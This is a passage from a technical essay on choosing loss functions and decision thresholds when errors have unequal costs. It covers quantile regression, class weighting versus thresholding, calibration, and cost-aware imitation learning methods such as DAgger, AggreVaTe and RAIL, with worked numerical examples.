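Under linex loss, the shift is proportional to the variance rather than the standard deviation, and Granger explains why in the 1999 paper. Doubling every error multiplies the cost by 2 under linlin loss and by 4 under piecewise quadratic loss. For any loss that scales by a fixed factor in this way, the best forecast is the mean plus a constant number of standard deviations, provided the distribution keeps its shape and only its spread changes. Linex loss doesn't scale this way, because doubling a large error can multiply its cost by thousands.

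In the next table, the first two losses use the 9 to 1 ratio. The linex parameter is 0.256, which gives the same forecast as linlin when the standard deviation is 10.

| Standard deviation | Linlin forecast | Piecewise quadratic forecast | Linex forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102.6 | 101.7 | 100.5 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 108.6 | 112.8 |
| 20 | 125.6 | 117.2 | 151.3 |

Under linlin loss, 10% of outcomes exceed the forecast in every row. Under linex loss, the share is 40% in the first row, 10% in the second and 0.5% in the third. In the third row, with b set to 1, the expected linex loss is 13 at the best forecast and about 500,000 at the mean. Someone who fitted the curve to modest errors probably didn't intend such a large difference, but a rise in volatility is enough to take the forecast outside the range of the fit.

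Linex also requires the outcome's upper tail to be thin. If that tail follows a power law, as is common for financial losses, the expected linex loss is infinite for every forecast, so no forecast is optimal.

### Learning the quantile from data

The formulas so far assume the distribution is known. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed how to estimate a quantile directly from data, as a function of inputs such as speed or weather. Their method, quantile regression, trains a model on what is usually called the pinball loss, which is linlin loss rescaled so that the two costs add up to 1. For the 0.9 quantile, each unit of under-prediction adds 0.9 to the loss and each unit of over-prediction adds 0.1. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces such losses back at least to Edgeworth in 1888, but knows of nobody before the 1970s who thought of running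 regressions for quantiles other than the median.

The gradient of the pinball loss shows why the method works. If the outcome is above the model's prediction, the gradient with respect to the prediction is −0.9, whether the outcome is above by a centimetre or a kilometre. If it is below, the gradient is +0.1. A training step moves the prediction against the gradient, so each outcome above pushes it up by 0.9 times the step size, and each outcome below pushes it down by 0.1 times the step size. The pushes cancel when there are nine outcomes below for every one above. Nothing in this argument involves a bell curve or any other assumed shape, because training only counts how many outcomes are on each side. (At an error of exactly zero the gradient isn't defined, and software can use any value between the two.)

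For a linear model with a constant term, n observations and p coefficients, Koenker shows that the number N of observations strictly below the fitted line satisfies N ≤ 0.9n ≤ N + p, apart from coincidental ties. With 1,000 observations and 5 coefficients, between 895 and 900 observations are below the line.

This count covers all the training data together, so it doesn't guarantee 90% in each kind of situation. In the earlier mixture, the standard deviation is 2 half the time and 14 the other half. A quantile regression without any input that separates the two would add a margin of 11.8 everywhere, which is enough in practically all calm cases but only 80% of volatile ones. Training on the pinball loss therefore solves the fixed-margin problem only if the model has inputs that predict the spread and is flexible enough to use them.

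If the true quantile isn't a linear function of the inputs, linear quantile regression still estimates the linear predictor with the lowest expected asymmetric loss, as Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val discuss in their work on US wages. But that predictor's forecasts may be far too low in some of the situations that matter most.

Quantiles are also convenient when a developer trains on a transformed outcome. If a model estimates the 0.9 quantile of the logarithm of stopping distance, undoing the logarithm gives the 0.9 quantile of the distance itself. Undoing the logarithm of an estimated mean or expectile generally doesn't give the mean or expectile of the distance.

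### The far tail

A cost ratio of 99 requires the 0.99 quantile, which only 1 in 100 outcomes exceeds. A ratio of 1,000, like the one between accelerating and slowing down in the earlier braking example, requires roughly the 0.999 quantile, which only 1 in 1,000 exceeds. In a sample of 100 observations, there is a 37% chance that none exceeds the true 0.99 quantile, and such a sample contains hardly any information about how much further the tail extends.

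Training on small batches has a related difficulty. Once a model is close to the 0.99 quantile, 99% of examples push its prediction down slightly and 1% push it up 99 times as hard. More than half of batches of 64 examples therefore contain none that push it up.

*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) gives a rule of thumb for when the usual confidence intervals are trustworthy: about 30 expected observations beyond the quantile for each coefficient in the model. A model with 10 coefficients therefore needs about 30,000 observations for the 0.99 quantile and 300,000 for the 0.999 quantile. Even this can be optimistic. In a simulation with 200 draws from the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the usual normal approximation was still clearly worse than one designed for extremes when 40 observations were expected beyond the quantile, and it caught up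 only at 60.

The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve, then estimate its mean and standard deviation and apply the formula. If the outcomes do follow a bell curve, estimating the quantile directly takes more data for the same precision. In large samples, it needs about 1.6 times as many observations at the 0.9 quantile, 3.8 times as many at 0.99 and 15 times as many at 0.999.

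Assuming a bell curve saves the most data at extreme quantiles, but it can also cause the largest errors there. Suppose the outcomes have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 but follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric like the bell curve but has heavier tails. At the 0.9 quantile, the bell-curve formula gives 112.8 instead of the true 109.5, so it is slightly too cautious. At the 0.999 quantile, it gives 130.9 instead of 159.0, and outcomes exceed the forecast more than six times as often as intended. Someone who checked the formula only at the 0.9 quantile could wrongly conclude that it errs on the safe side.

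When fewer than one observation is expected beyond the quantile, Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend estimating a less extreme quantile and extrapolating from it. They assume that the tail approximately follows a power law with index ξ, which is larger for heavier tails. A level that is ten times less likely to be exceeded is then about 10^ξ times as far from the centre. If the 0.99 quantile is 25 units above the centre, the 0.999 quantile is about 44 units above it when ξ is 0.25 and about 79 when ξ is 0.5.

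The forecaster has to estimate ξ from the same few extreme observations. The method also assumes that extreme events don't cluster, so one market crash is unlikely to directly follow another. Road hazards probably do cluster, since a road with one icy bend tends to have more. A thousand extreme observations from three cold nights therefore provide much less information than a thousand from separate nights.

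A large cost ratio therefore creates a statistical problem that changing the loss cannot solve. At a ratio of 9, there is plenty of data on both sides of the quantile, so the pinball loss needs no assumed distribution. At a ratio of 1,000, the forecast requires either a very large number of observations or an assumption about the tail.

### Outliers and the choice of loss

This example shows how differently the losses respond to a single extreme outcome. Suppose the 19 past outcomes are the whole numbers from 91 to 109, and the forecaster picks the number with the lowest average loss over them. The costs are 9 and 1, and the linex parameter is 0.256 as before. The second column gives the forecasts if the largest outcome had been 209 instead of 109.

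| Loss | Forecast from 91 to 109 | Forecast with 209 in place of 109 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100.0 | 105.3 |
| Linlin (pinball) | 108.0 | 108.0 |
| Piecewise quadratic | 104.7 | 136.0 |
| Linex | 103.3 | 197.5 |

The linlin forecast doesn't change, because the number of outcomes above it hasn't changed. The piecewise quadratic forecast moves six times as far as the mean does, because the outlier has nine times the weight of the outcomes below the forecast. The linex forecast depends almost entirely on the outlier.

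If 209 comes from a typing error or a broken sensor, linlin is clearly the best choice. If it is a real event, the choice depends on how harm grows with the size of the shortfall. If harm is proportional to the shortfall, as it is under linlin costs, raising the forecast by one unit reduces the harm in that case by 9 whether the outcome was 109 or 209, so it is right to ignore the difference. If a shortfall of 100 is much more than a hundred times as bad as a shortfall of 1, linlin leaves out the extra harm that the developer cares about. One of the other losses then represents the harm better, but a single bad record can ruin the forecast, so someone has to check the extreme observations by hand.

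*An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) states that expectiles are faster to compute than quantiles, give smoother estimates and make better use of the data, but that both have disadvantages. Expectiles have these advantages because they use the size of each error, which also makes them sensitive to outliers.

A developer might instead want to forecast the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, which finance calls conditional value-at-risk. In the running example this is 117.5. It reflects how bad the tail is, not only where it begins. But Gneiting proves that, over broad classes of distributions, no loss function has this average as its unique best forecast. So a developer can't train a model to output it just by choosing the right loss for a single output, as they can with a quantile or an expectile. They can instead estimate the quantile first and then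 average the outcomes above it, which again requires enough outcomes in the tail.

The evaluation has to use the same loss the developer chose for the forecast. Under squared error, the 112.8 forecast scores 264 on average and the mean scores 100, so a standard benchmark would rank the cautious forecast far behind. Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price shows how a mismatch can mislead. One forecaster knows the true process and always predicts its current mean, while a "pessimist" predicts 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. If the informed forecaster is told that absolute error will be used and predicts the median instead, its absolute error falls to 0.86.

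Gneiting concludes that anyone asking for a forecast should either state the loss in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the 0.9 quantile. Even then, the forecast suits only one cost ratio. A user with a ratio of 50 needs the 0.98 quantile, and can't recover it from a model that outputs only the 0.9 quantile without assuming a shape for the distribution. Granger therefore recommends that forecasters generally provide the whole predicted distribution, so that each user can work out the best forecast for their own costs.

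## Whether to put the costs into training or into the decision

When a decision is yes or no, such as whether to raise an alarm, the whole predicted distribution is a single number, the probability p of harm. A system can be made more cautious by lowering the decision threshold for p or by giving harmful cases extra weight in training. With a flexible enough model and enough data, both methods lead to the same decisions. The choice depends on how far real models fall short of those conditions and on who uses the output.

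### The threshold that follows from the cost ratio

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed hazard costs r, and correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alarm then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and staying silent has an expected cost of rp. The alarm is cheaper when rp > 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + r).

The decision threshold is 50% when r is 1, 10% when r is 9, and 1% when r is 99. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends training on the data as they are, then using the model's probabilities to find the action with the lowest expected cost. This can mean acting as if something improbable were true. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

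The bank's costs also depend on the size of the payment. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing therefore has the higher expected value when the probability of fraud is above (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). This threshold is about 15% for a $100 payment and 2% for a $10,000 payment, but the bank can use the same model to estimate the probability of fraud for both.

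### What weighting does to the probabilities

The other route multiplies the training loss by a weight w on every case in which harm occurred. If the true probability of harm is p and the model outputs q, the average weighted log loss is

−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This is lowest where wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so the best output is

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

In terms of odds, q/(1 − q) is w times p/(1 − p).

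| True probability of harm | Output with w = 9 | Output with w = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 33% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

With w = 99, a true probability of 1% comes out as 50%. The output exceeds 50% exactly when wp > 1 − p, which is the condition for raising the alarm at a cost ratio of w. So a weighted model with the usual 50% threshold and an unweighted model with a 1% threshold raise the alarm in the same situations. The weighting doesn't destroy the true probability either, because the formula can be inverted:

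p = q/(q + w(1 − q)).

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derived the same formulas for every smooth, strictly proper loss with two outcomes. They then trained networks with weights equivalent to w = 1, 9 and 99 to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were positive. The unweighted outputs matched the observed rates of pneumonia. The weighted outputs were too high by about the predicted amount, and applying the inverse formula made them match too. But Caplin and colleagues averaged 80 networks for each image, and they think this probably explains why the corrected outputs were so well calibrated. A single network may be overconfident, so anyone using one should check the corrected probabilities before relying on them.

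Duplicating harmful cases or discarding harmless ones has much the same effect as weighting. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated medical data in which 1% of patients had the outcome. Balancing the two groups is equivalent to w = 99 here, so by the formula the predicted log odds should be too high by ln 99, or about 4.6. In the simulations, they were typically too high by 4.5 or more.

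A weighted model that isn't labelled as weighted is dangerous because its users may account for the same costs again. If a developer trains with w = 99 and a hospital then applies a 1% threshold to the outputs, the alarm goes off when the true probability is only about 0.01%, as if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data on ovarian tumours, where acting on the outputs of rebalanced models at thresholds of 30% or more was worse than treating nobody.

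### The case for keeping prediction and decision apart

Putting the costs into the decision allows the cost ratio to change without retraining the model. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) lists the situations in which this helps most: when the costs are unknown at training time, when they change later, when the model is too expensive to retrain, and when it is available only through an API. Two hospitals that disagree about the harm of a missed tumour can share one model and set their own thresholds. A threshold is also easier to inspect and dispute than a cost weight used in training, which leaves no visible trace in the finished model.

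Separation doesn't require the model to be right about each case. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, prove that if a model is calibrated and its output is the only information available, the cost-based threshold is the best possible rule, however wrong the individual probabilities are. They also prove that when inputs almost never repeat, no test on a validation set can reliably tell whether the individual probabilities are close to the truth. The argument for separation relies instead on calibration, which a developer can test.

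There is also evidence that rebalancing often doesn't help. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, it never improved the typical ability to rank patients by risk, and discarding harmless cases often made the ranking worse. With 2,500 patients and 25 events, discarding left only about 50 patients to learn from. In the tumour data, the unweighted models with a 50% threshold caught about 30% of cancers. Either rebalancing or lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised this to roughly 70%, and the two methods gave similar numbers of false alarms.

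Elkan gives a reason to expect this from some kinds of model. A Bayesian classifier learns what each class looks like separately, so changing the proportions of the classes changes only its estimate of how common each one is. Decision trees also choose nearly the same splits when the proportions change. But pruning, which removes branches that don't improve accuracy, can reduce a tree to a single node that predicts every case is safe when harmful cases are rare. Such a tree gives every case the same probability, so no threshold can separate the harmful cases from the safe ones. Elkan therefore advises against pruning a tree whose probabilities will be used for decisions.

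Some of the evidence for weighting depends on the choice of metric. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) judged its weighted analysis better by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The weighted analysis was better on one class and worse on the other, a trade-off that a lower threshold would also have produced. Balanced accuracy also has a built-in cost ratio. If 1% of cases are harmful, it weights each miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, regardless of how severe the harm is.

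### Models that cannot be accurate everywhere

The simulations favour separation in one respect, because they fitted logistic models to outcomes generated from a logistic formula, which gave the models the right form. A small model of a more complicated process has to be inaccurate somewhere, and the training loss affects where.

Suppose three kinds of road situation are equally common, with hazard probabilities of 1%, 17% and 55%. A miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 10%. The model is so small that it can output only two different probabilities.

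Ordinary log loss is lowest when the model groups the first two situations at 9% and gives the third 55%. This model is perfectly calibrated, but it raises the alarm only in the third situation, at an expected cost of 0.69 per case. Lowering the threshold below 9% would raise the alarm in every situation, at a cost of 0.76. With w = 9, the loss is lowest when the model groups the last two situations instead. It then raises the alarm in both, and the cost is 0.46, a third less than the unweighted model's cost at its best threshold.

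This doesn't contradict the proof that the cost-based threshold is optimal, because that proof only compares ways of using the same outputs. Weighting changed the outputs themselves, and the new ones separate the situations where the decision changes.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, develop this into a general argument for weighting. They prove that if the model can represent the true probabilities, thresholding an unweighted model is the best method in the limit of unlimited data. Otherwise the best model can depend on the cost ratio. In their example, a straight line has to separate two clouds of points with different shapes. The lowest-cost line rotates as the cost ratio changes, and the lines at the two extremes are at right angles. Changing the threshold can't reproduce this because it only shifts the line without rotating it.

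The practical difference between weighting and thresholding varies. In that example, thresholding came close to the best line when the training set was large, because most of the extra mistakes were of the less serious kind. On two real datasets with 306 and 748 cases, weighting brought no substantial benefit. On records of 1,000 German loan applicants, a thresholded model earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant and a weighted one 19.8. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7, so the averages alone are weak evidence of a difference, although a paired sign test did favour the weighted model (p < 0.01).

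The same argument applies to decisions with more than two options. A route planner needs accurate travel times only where an error would change the route. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) object that the usual training loss does not account for the decision that follows. They train the predictor on the quality of the resulting decisions instead. According to the review *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019), this method outperformed the traditional approach on shortest-path, assignment and portfolio problems.

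Dmochowski and colleagues warn that when costs are very unequal, weighting brings the useful sample size closer to the number of costly cases than to the total. A standard formula for this size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 10,000 cases, 100 of them harmful and weighted w = 99 and the rest weighted 1, it gives about 396. The model is then more likely to fit chance features of those 100 cases. In very large networks, the weights can also lose their effect altogether.

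### When the probabilities are wrong

A cost-based threshold works well only if the probabilities near it are accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) shows this with a made-up decision tree for detecting osteoarthritis, which sorts patients into three equal groups with disease probabilities of 15%, 40% and 75%. Missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third.

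Compared with a 50% threshold, this changes the decision only for the middle group, and the expected cost falls from 0.450 to 0.383 per patient. Jakaite and Schetinin call this a 17.4% reduction, but they divide the saving by the lower cost. Relative to the original cost, the reduction is 14.8%. They then consider an overconfident model that triples the logarithm of the odds. It outputs 22.9% for the middle group, which is below the threshold, so the saving disappears.

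The overconfident model still ranks the groups correctly, so changing the threshold can recover the saving. This model turns a true probability of one third into 11%, and setting the threshold at 11% puts the middle group above it again. Elkan recommends this adjustment for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. The developer tries different thresholds on data with known outcomes and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that recalibrating the probabilities, unlike this search, needs to be done only once.

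Perez-Lebel and colleagues work out how much miscalibration costs. Suppose harm actually follows in a share c of the cases that get a certain output. If the output is on the wrong side of the threshold, the extra cost per case is

(1 + r) × |c − 1/(1 + r)|,

in units of one false alarm. If it is on the right side, the extra cost is zero. With r = 99, a model that outputs 0.5% where harm follows in 3% of cases incurs an extra cost of 2 per case. A model that outputs 60% where the true share is 90% incurs none, because the alarm goes off either way.

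Overall calibration scores are therefore a poor guide to how much recalibration will help. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained language classifiers on 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. Their estimate of the cost of miscalibration closely tracked the benefit of recalibration (r² = 0.88), while standard calibration scores barely tracked it. They recalibrated with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from the model's outputs to the observed frequencies. It improved decisions more than newer methods and was at least ten times as fast.

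Recalibration can't separate cases that have very different risks but get the same output. The small model above gives 9% to situations with risks of 1% and 17%, which is correct only on average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting loss "grouping regret" and show that it matters most when the calibrated probability is close to the threshold. Reducing it requires more information from the inputs. In their tests, retraining a network's last layer or training a second model on top of the first improved decisions more than recalibration did, but the slowest version took about ten million times as much computing time.

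*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) gives an extreme case of grouping, in which a model always outputs the average rate and is still calibrated. If 0.8% of situations are hazardous, this model outputs 0.8% every time and never raises the alarm at a 1% threshold. The paper also shows that training for the worst case across several populations can leave a model better calibrated for some of them than for others. A single threshold would then protect those populations unequally.

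### Outputs that take effect without a further decision

A threshold is useful only if something applies it before the output takes effect. Many policies, including most language models, have no step that does this. With a language model, the harm may also come from the whole answer rather than from any one token.

Suppose a policy raises an alarm at random with the probability it outputs. The true probability of a hazard is 5%, and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. If the policy is calibrated, it stays silent 95% of the time, and its expected cost is 4.75 per case. If it is trained with w = 99, it raises the alarm 84% of the time, and the cost falls to 1.59. A threshold rule would always raise the alarm in this case, at a cost of 0.95. Weighting thus removes most of the avoidable cost when no decision rule is available, but a rule is better where one can be added. For example,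 a separate classifier could estimate the probability that a finished answer is harmful and block the answer if that probability exceeds the threshold.

An imitator needs such an estimate anyway, because its own probabilities are about the expert's actions and can't be compared with 1/(1 + r).

### Choosing between the two

The default should be separation, because it is easier to check and to change. A developer can proceed as follows:

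1. If something can act on a probability of harm before the output takes effect, train that predictor without weights, recalibrate it on fresh data, and set the threshold at 1/(1 + r).
2. Check calibration near the threshold. Knowing the true rate to within a factor of two, at 95% confidence, takes about 8 harmful cases. That means about 800 cases with outputs near 1%, or 8,000 with outputs near 0.1%.
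3. If the model is small for the task and the costs are stable, also train a weighted version. Compare the total cost of errors on new data, and switch only if the weighted version is cheaper by more than chance would explain. Then recalibrate its outputs, so that nobody mistakes them for plain probabilities or adds the same caution twice.
4. If outputs take effect directly and no check can be added, put the costs into training.

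## Training an imitator on consequences as well as agreement

A driving policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects which situations come next. The harm from a wrong action therefore depends on whether the car can recover. A log of expert actions doesn't show whether it can, so a developer who wants to train on consequences needs another source of information about them.

### Copying the expert in the imitator's own situations

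Behaviour cloning fits the policy only to situations the expert encountered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the extra cost this can cause. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action in a share ε of the expert's situations, a trip has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because it has T chances to make its first mistake and may then spend up to T steps in situations the expert never encountered. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, the bound is 40.

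Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would be right in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat. At the end, keep the version that does best on validation.

The policy now learns how the expert would recover from the policy's own mistakes. If it disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations it reaches itself, its excess cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost-to-go, the total future cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 1, the bound in the example falls from 40 to 0.2. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 40.

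Part of DAgger's apparent advantage comes from the loss function used in the comparison. The T² bound applies to cloning methods that count disagreements with the expert. Foster and colleagues prove that with log loss the excess cost grows only in proportion to T, if the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent it with one rule for all time steps. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this in the worst case. They still think that interaction probably helps in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

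### Driving off the cliff

DAgger compares the imitator with the expert in the states the imitator reaches, but it still counts every disagreement equally. In Ross and Bagnell's cliff example, the expert keeps going straight once the car has gone over the edge, which is easy to copy. An imitator can therefore agree with the expert more often by driving off immediately than by staying on a road where the right steering is hard to predict.

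Suppose a trip has 200 steps. One policy stays on the road but disagrees with the expert at four steps, with a penalty of 1 each time. Another drives off the road at the first step, with a penalty of 100, and agrees with the expert at the other 199.

| Policy | Share of states with a disagreement | Cost of each | Expected cost per step | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the road | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 4 |
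| Drives off | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |

The second policy scores four times better on agreement, but its cost is 25 times as high. A rough cost estimate is enough to correct this, because any figure above 4 for driving off the cliff ranks the two policies correctly.

The proof behind the DAgger bound also shows why cost-to-go is the right weight for each mistake. A policy's excess cost over the expert exactly equals the average amount its action adds to the expert's cost-to-go at each step, summed over all steps. The bound uTε uses the worst case instead of this average. If one in a thousand of the first policy's disagreements cost 100 instead of 1, its true excess cost would be about 4.4 per trip, but uTε would be 400.

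### AggreVaTe step by step

Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, AggreVaTe ("aggregate values to imitate"), trains on these costs directly. In the first round, the expert does the driving, apart from one trial action per trip. Each later round works like this:

1. Start a trip with the current policy in control.
2. Stop it at a random time t and try an action, which can be chosen at random.
3. Let the expert finish the trip.
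4. Record the situation, the time, the action tried, and the cost from that moment to the end.
5. After many such trips, add the records to those from earlier rounds, and train a policy to choose actions with a low recorded cost.

Step 5 is cost-sensitive classification, which means choosing among actions when each wrong choice has its own cost. A simple method is to train a model with squared error to predict each action's cost-to-go, then choose the action with the lowest prediction. After N rounds, the developer keeps the best policy found.

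If an action near the cliff leaves the expert unable to avoid the fall, the record contains the cost of the fall, but if the expert can still steer back, it contains only the small cost of a correction. The policy therefore learns to avoid the first kind of action much more strongly than the second, although both differ from what the expert would have done.

This information takes many trips to collect, because a 200-step trip gives AggreVaTe only one record, while DAgger gets up to 200 labelled situations from it. Trying random actions near a real cliff is also too dangerous, so in practice AggreVaTe needs a simulator or an expert who can estimate the cost without finishing the trip.

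The guarantee, for unlimited data in each round, is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O(Q_max T log T / (αN)).

- J(π̂) and J(π*) are the expected total costs of the learned policy and the expert.
- T is the number of decisions in a trip.
- ε_class is the average extra cost-to-go, compared with the best action in each situation, of the best policy the learner can represent. It is measured on the situations collected during training.
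- ε_regret is the average extra cost of the policies used during training, compared with the best single policy in hindsight. With a suitable learning method it shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.
- The last term covers early rounds in which the expert may share the driving. Q_max is the largest cost-to-go the expert can face, and α is larger when the expert's share falls faster. This term also shrinks to zero as N grows.

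In the long run, the excess cost is at most T times ε_class. The guarantee is weaker with the simple regression method and random trial actions, because the bound then depends on the square root of the regression error, so halving the bound requires cutting that error to a quarter.

### When only the expert can drive the narrow road

AggreVaTe records the costs that follow when the expert takes over, but after training the learner has to act without the expert. Ross and Bagnell give a counterexample in which two roads lead to the goal. One is short and very narrow, with cliffs on either side, and the other is longer but safe. The expert can drive the narrow road, but no policy the learner can represent gets through without falling.

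Suppose the narrow road costs the expert 10 and the long road 20, while a fall costs 1,000. The records show a cost of 10 for turning onto the narrow road and 20 for the long one, so the learner takes the narrow road and falls. The records are accurate for the expert, but the learner's cost on the narrow road is about 100 times what they show. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless here because no available policy can match the expert's low-cost actions on the narrow road, which makes ε_class large.

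A cost-to-go estimated from an expert is therefore too optimistic for a weaker learner, especially where success depends on skill the learner lacks. An older method, SEARN, avoids this in principle by having the current policy, rather than the expert, finish the trip, but Ross and Bagnell consider that impractical for imitation learning. SEARN's estimates are also too pessimistic early in training, when a policy that crashes on both roads gives no reason to prefer the safe one.

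Another option is to restrict the expert, because excellent driving can still be a bad example for a student that sees less. Driving simulators often use an expert program that knows the exact position and speed of every road user, including those the student's cameras can't see. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) made such an expert ignore road users outside the camera view, slow down in the dark and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning. The expert's own score stayed the same. A student trained on its demonstrations by ordinary imitation improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes, averaged over three training runs. On a benchmark of short routes, it improved only from 83.6 to 84.9.

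*RoG-DAgger* (2026) also matches the expert's field of view to the student's, and it checks whether a situation is still solvable before using the expert's correction. This deals with part of the cliff problem, since a correction can't help after the car has gone over the edge. The check assumes that other road users won't react for a short time, so it can be wrong when they change their plans.

### Penalizing the worst outcomes

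A correctly measured average cost can still hide rare disasters. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) reports an example from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to fool it. On several simulated movement tasks, GAIL's policies had very bad runs more often than the expert did.

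RAIL adds the average cost of the worst 10% of runs to GAIL's objective. To compute this average, training uses an extra adjustable number, ν. The average is the minimum over ν of

ν + 10 × (average amount by which a run's cost exceeds ν),

where runs that cost less than ν count as zero. The minimum is at the 0.9 quantile of the costs. For example, if 18 runs cost 1, one costs 10 and one costs 50, the worst 10% cost 30 on average. Setting ν to 10 gives 10 + 10 × 40/20, which is also 30. The average over all 20 runs is only 3.9. Training adjusts ν along with the policy.

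RAIL had a lower tail cost than GAIL on all five tasks. On the simulated humanoid, the average cost of the worst 10% of runs was −4,591 for the expert, −1,299 for GAIL and −4,640 for RAIL, where lower is better. On a reaching task, the figures in the same order were 6.3, 13.3 and 9.4, so RAIL closed only part of the gap between GAIL and the expert. But each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst 10% was five runs.

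RAIL's training cost comes from the discriminator, so the "worst" runs are those that look least like the expert's, not necessarily those that do the most harm. This worked on tasks where runs unlike the expert's usually go badly. It would not help with an overtaking manoeuvre that is almost identical to the human's but ends in a collision.

### Limiting a known cost

Sometimes a sensor can measure the harm directly, for example by counting the steps a robot spends in a dangerous area. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that such a signal is available but nobody has stated an acceptable limit. They use the expert's average measured harm as the limit and train the policy to imitate the expert without exceeding it.

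Their first method multiplies the cost by a weight λ and adds it to the GAIL objective. After each round,

new λ = old λ + step size × (policy's average cost − expert's average cost).

The weight λ rises when the policy's cost is higher than the expert's and falls when it is lower. A second version also tunes λ on held-out data. A third version has no weight. If the policy is over the cost limit, the next update only reduces cost, and otherwise it only improves imitation.

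Plain GAIL took more penalized steps than the expert on all 12 simulated tasks. On one running task, it earned 95% of the expert's reward but took 392 more penalized steps per run than the expert, which took 548. The second version earned 81% of the expert's reward on that task and stayed within the limit. Across all 12 tasks, it stayed within the limit on 6, and its largest excess was 13 steps, on a task where the expert took 197. The version without a weight stayed within the limit on 7 tasks and never exceeded it by more than 5 steps, though it often earned less reward.

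With these methods, the developer doesn't have to choose a cost ratio, but they copy the expert's level of risk, including the 197 unsafe steps. The limit also applies to the average, so a policy that is usually safer than the expert but occasionally much worse can satisfy it. RAIL was meant to address this problem.

### Small errors that grow

Small errors can compound even when the costs are known. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* constructs problems in which the policy's error when it acts is, up to a ceiling, at least proportional to 1.05^H times the achievable training error, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200. The error grows this way even though the systems are stable, meaning the effect of any single disturbance fades quickly if the policy doesn't react to it.

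The policy's own corrections make its errors grow. In the proof, the learner faces one of two systems and has too little data to tell which. Each system has an expert whose corrections stabilize it but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Any corrections the learner makes to imitate the expert amplify errors in one of the systems. In simulations of such a system, applying no control eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies did.

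The result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. It applies even to methods that are given the true cost function, as long as they learn only from recorded demonstrations. A developer who adds a collision penalty to a fixed log therefore shouldn't expect it to stop errors from compounding. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the simulations, as did diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that uses demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in every case. This is a strong reason to let the policy act during training, as DAgger and AggreVaTe do.

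### Collision costs in recent driving systems

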